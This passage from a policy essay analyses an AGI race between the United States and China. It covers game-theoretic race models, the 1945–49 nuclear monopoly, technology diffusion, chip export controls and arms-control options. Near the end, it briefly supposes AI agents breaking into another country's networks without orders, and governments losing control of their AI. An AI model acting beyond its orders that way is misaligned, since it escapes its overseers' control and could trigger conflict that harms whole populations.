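Abraham and colleagues show how beliefs about the prize affect the choice between care and speed. In their model, two equally capable countries each decide whether to develop AGI carefully or hurry. The first to build it gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B* from adopting it later. If either hurries, both pay a cost, *c*, for the added danger. A careful country has a chance *x* of beating one that hurries, where *x* is less than 50%. Hurrying is the better choice whatever the other does if

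(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 30%, the left side is 1.6. The table shows one country's expected payoff at two levels of danger.

| What the two countries do | If *c* is 1 | If *c* is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country hurries | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both hurry | 5 | 4 |
| Only the other country hurries | 3.4 | 2.4 |

When the cost is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and when it is 2, they are in a stag hunt.

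Now suppose both governments come to believe that the loser will also lose its independence, and *B* falls from 2 to −10. The left side of the condition rises to 4, and a danger of 2 no longer stops either government from hurrying. So believing that the competition is existential can destroy an agreement that would otherwise have held, even if the belief is false. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reaches a related result, that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead has a large effect on who wins.

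Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until someone builds AGI. In that version, restraint is easier if AGI is probably far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Their model leaves out the possibility that coming second is better because a latecomer can copy the leader and learn from its accidents. It also treats the two countries as identical, although China and the United States differ.

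A country that is behind may take the greatest risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if it isn't very capable or if the two sides are only moderately hostile. A laggard is dangerous when it has a bitter rival and a real chance of winning.

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, explain why money may not work. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to compete, so the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge, by contrast, keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nuclear states similarly offer help with civilian nuclear power to countries that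 give up the bomb.

When the prize for winning is large, this bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is moderate, because a country slightly behind would rather try to win and a leader far ahead has no reason to share. Anthropic's plan to widen the American lead might therefore make the United States less likely to be overtaken but also remove its reason to bargain. Aschenbrenner would accept that, since he thinks a treaty between equals would collapse and wants the United States to impose safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States reached that position, and that an American government with such power might not care much about safety.

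### What earlier leads achieved

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The Americans supplied the city by air until the blockade ended, but they couldn't dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

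One reason is that the United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947, too few to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war. Meanwhile, Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that sole possession of the world's most powerful weapon doesn't always lead to domination. A lead in AI might be more dangerous, because a government could copy a superintelligent system far more quickly than the United States could build bombs in 1947, and the system could help design its successor. A less scrupulous leader might also have used the nuclear monopoly differently. The Soviet response is less reassuring, because Stalin's government raced to build its own bomb as though it might be conquered.

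Ordinary national power seems to depend more on using a technology widely than on having it first. Jeffrey Ding argues this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which covers three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised production across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan overtook American companies in consumer electronics and memory chips. Many people expected Japan to become the leading economic power, but the United States made wider use of computers and stayed ahead.

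Ding attributes the difference largely to education. The United States educated large numbers of ordinary engineers who could adapt a new technology to local needs, while its rivals did better at producing elite scientists or dominating a few industries. On this view, a country with the best AI model could lose to one whose hospitals, farms and small factories used the second-best model well.

Three cases can't prove a general law, and AI may be an exception. The technologies in those cases took decades to spread, partly because people had to learn how to use them. An AI that could do engineers' work might spread much faster. Ding's theory also concerns economic growth, so it can't rule out a sudden military breakthrough. It is most useful against the claim that whoever builds the best model first will automatically have the strongest economy.

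### American and Chinese policy

The American government describes AI development as a race. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race* and has promised to remove regulations that it thinks slow American companies down. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

The government's actions have been less consistent. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that the United States isn't fully committed to a race. The profits from chip sales may also explain these decisions.

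In November 2026 the government tightened the controls again. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which let them use the chips without importing them. The law firm Morrison Foerster says a rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

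A rough calculation suggests that would add three months to Moonshot's average lag. If Moonshot released a model every six months and each was three months behind on release, its lag would grow to nine months before the next release and average six. With twelve months between releases, the average would be nine months, even if each new model were still only three months behind. The extra three months would be useful to American companies, but they are well short of the years that Aschenbrenner associates with superiority like that of the Gulf War. Other Chinese companies might lose less than Moonshot, or find other ways of getting chips.

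The controls could create a risk that this calculation leaves out. A country that expects to keep falling behind has a reason to act before its position gets worse. Taiwan, which China claims, makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so a struggle over chips adds to the tension in the place where China and the United States are already most likely to fight.

In 2017 China announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption, including that more than 70% of the country should use AI agents and similar products by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. If Ding is right, these adoption targets matter more to China's long-term power than when it releases its next leading model, although a government can meet such targets without getting much benefit from the use.

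Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. China might be keeping a programme secret, and its companies do compete to build leading models. But a government that put winning above all else would probably use more of its scarce computing power for research and less for getting the whole country to use AI. There is a danger that China will start racing because Americans say a race is under way.

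Axios reports that after a summit in September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

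A channel for communicating about incidents could help prevent a war by mistake, for instance if one country's AI agents broke into the other's networks without orders. It would do nothing about Powell's commitment problem, which exists even when both sides understand each other perfectly. To address that problem, each government would need a way to check what the other was building.

China has objected to the American companies' proposals for a slowdown. A country that is behind gives up more by slowing down. If China is six months behind and both countries halve their speed, China would need twelve months to reach the current American level. Amodei wants China to take part, but his company also wants to restrict China's access to chips. A Chinese official could reasonably see the two together as an attempt to preserve the American lead. An offer to share safety research would be easier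 to accept, since neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI. For much the same reason, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Countries outside the contest

Most countries can't hope to win the race to build the strongest model, however much they hurry. Whether they face a threat to their independence depends largely on their neighbours and allies. Fearon expects AI to make armies more effective against opponents without nuclear weapons, and cites Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A small country with a hostile neighbour and no nuclear ally therefore has more to fear from a rival's modest military lead than China or the United States does.

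Russia is far behind in AI, but its large nuclear arsenal still protects it from invasion. North Korea has fewer weapons to hide, so its leaders have more reason to worry that better sensors could find them, and may be more tempted to automate their response to an attack.

For a country like Germany or Brazil, dependence is a more immediate problem than conquest. The American government can require licences for chips serving Chinese companies, and it could do the same to other customers. Open-weight models offer some protection because nobody can recall them, though a country still needs chips to run them. These countries also have to use AI well to get its economic benefits, but being a year late would reduce their income without threatening their existence. Their companies don't treat foreign competition as a matter of survival either, since European firms barely changed their plans when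 they learned how many firms in other countries had invested in AI.

Fearon thinks the greatest danger to national security may come from small groups rather than leading powers. AI could help terrorists make biological or chemical weapons, or spread distrust until a society can no longer act together. Being ahead of China would give the United States little protection from such groups, and a country that stayed out of the race would be just as exposed.
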